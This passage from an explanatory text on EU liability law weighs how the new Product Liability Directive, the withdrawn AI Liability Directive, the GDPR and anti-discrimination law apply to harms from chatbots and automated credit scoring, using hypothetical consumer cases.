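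The customer can answer that an assistant produces its answer by running, whereas a newspaper only carries words that someone has written. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". Answering questions is also what the assistant is for, so people are entitled to expect that it will not tell them to do something dangerous. The customer's argument seems stronger, particularly since the directive's articles contain no exception for information. But the company can point out that she still chose to put the coat on the heater, and that a broad reading would make almost every chatbot answer a possible basis for a product liability claim. The Court of Justice has not settled the question under the new directive.

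She would have a stronger claim if the same advice had come from a chatbot in the heater manufacturer's own app. A court deciding whether the heater is defective must consider its instructions for use, and it could treat the chatbot's answer as part of them. She would not need to prove that the chatbot is itself a defective product. She may have a better claim against the shop under the law on unfair commercial practices, because the assistant misled her about the risks of a product the shop sells.

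### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Compensation for many other harms still depends on national law, which usually requires proof that someone was at fault. On 28 September 2022, alongside the new Product Liability Directive, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier.

The proposal would have left the concept of fault to national law and helped victims with proof. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing damage. If the company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. The proposal also contained a presumption that a company's fault had caused what the AI system did. To use it, a victim would have had to establish three things:

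- The company had breached a duty meant to protect against this kind of damage.
- It was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one.
- The output, or the failure, had led to the damage.

For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the causal link. The company could have rebutted the presumption in every case.

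In February 2025 the Commission announced in its work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, saying that it foresaw no agreement between the Parliament and the Council. It left open whether it would propose something else. The announcement was part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules for business, and the Commission formally withdrew the proposal later that year.

Opponents of the proposal thought it was premature, because the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive had just become law and nobody yet knew which gaps they would leave. A draft opinion for the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal unnecessary. Companies also had reason to dislike its added disclosure duties. Axel Voss, the German conservative who was steering the proposal through the Parliament, opposed the withdrawal and argued that it would leave companies and victims with legal uncertainty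 and differing national rules.

Consumer groups wanted liability rules for AI but were never enthusiastic about the proposed AI Liability Directive. BEUC objected in 2022 that consumers would still have to prove a company's fault, which is close to impossible with a system they cannot examine. Its criticism was fair, although a weak tool for getting evidence is better than none. The opponents' case is reasonable for injuries and damaged property, where the new Product Liability Directive goes further than the withdrawn proposal. It is much weaker for harms that do not by themselves make a manufacturer liable under the Product Liability Directive, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss.

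The man who was refused credit because of someone else's debt may have a claim under the GDPR, which provides compensation for damage caused by unlawful use of personal data. The customer who kept an unwanted coat can rely on consumer law. Discrimination by the instalment score is harder to challenge. Under EU law, if a victim establishes facts that suggest ethnic discrimination, the shop must prove that there was none. But those facts are mostly refusal rates by district, which the shop holds. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU anti-discrimination law did not entitle a rejected job applicant to see the employer's information, though a court could take into account the employer's refusal to disclose it.

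The AI Liability Directive could have helped here, because a court could have ordered the shop or its software supplier to disclose evidence such as the refusal rates. It would have done less for customers who get worse terms because they are poor, since the proposal created no new prohibitions and EU anti-discrimination directives do not cover poverty.
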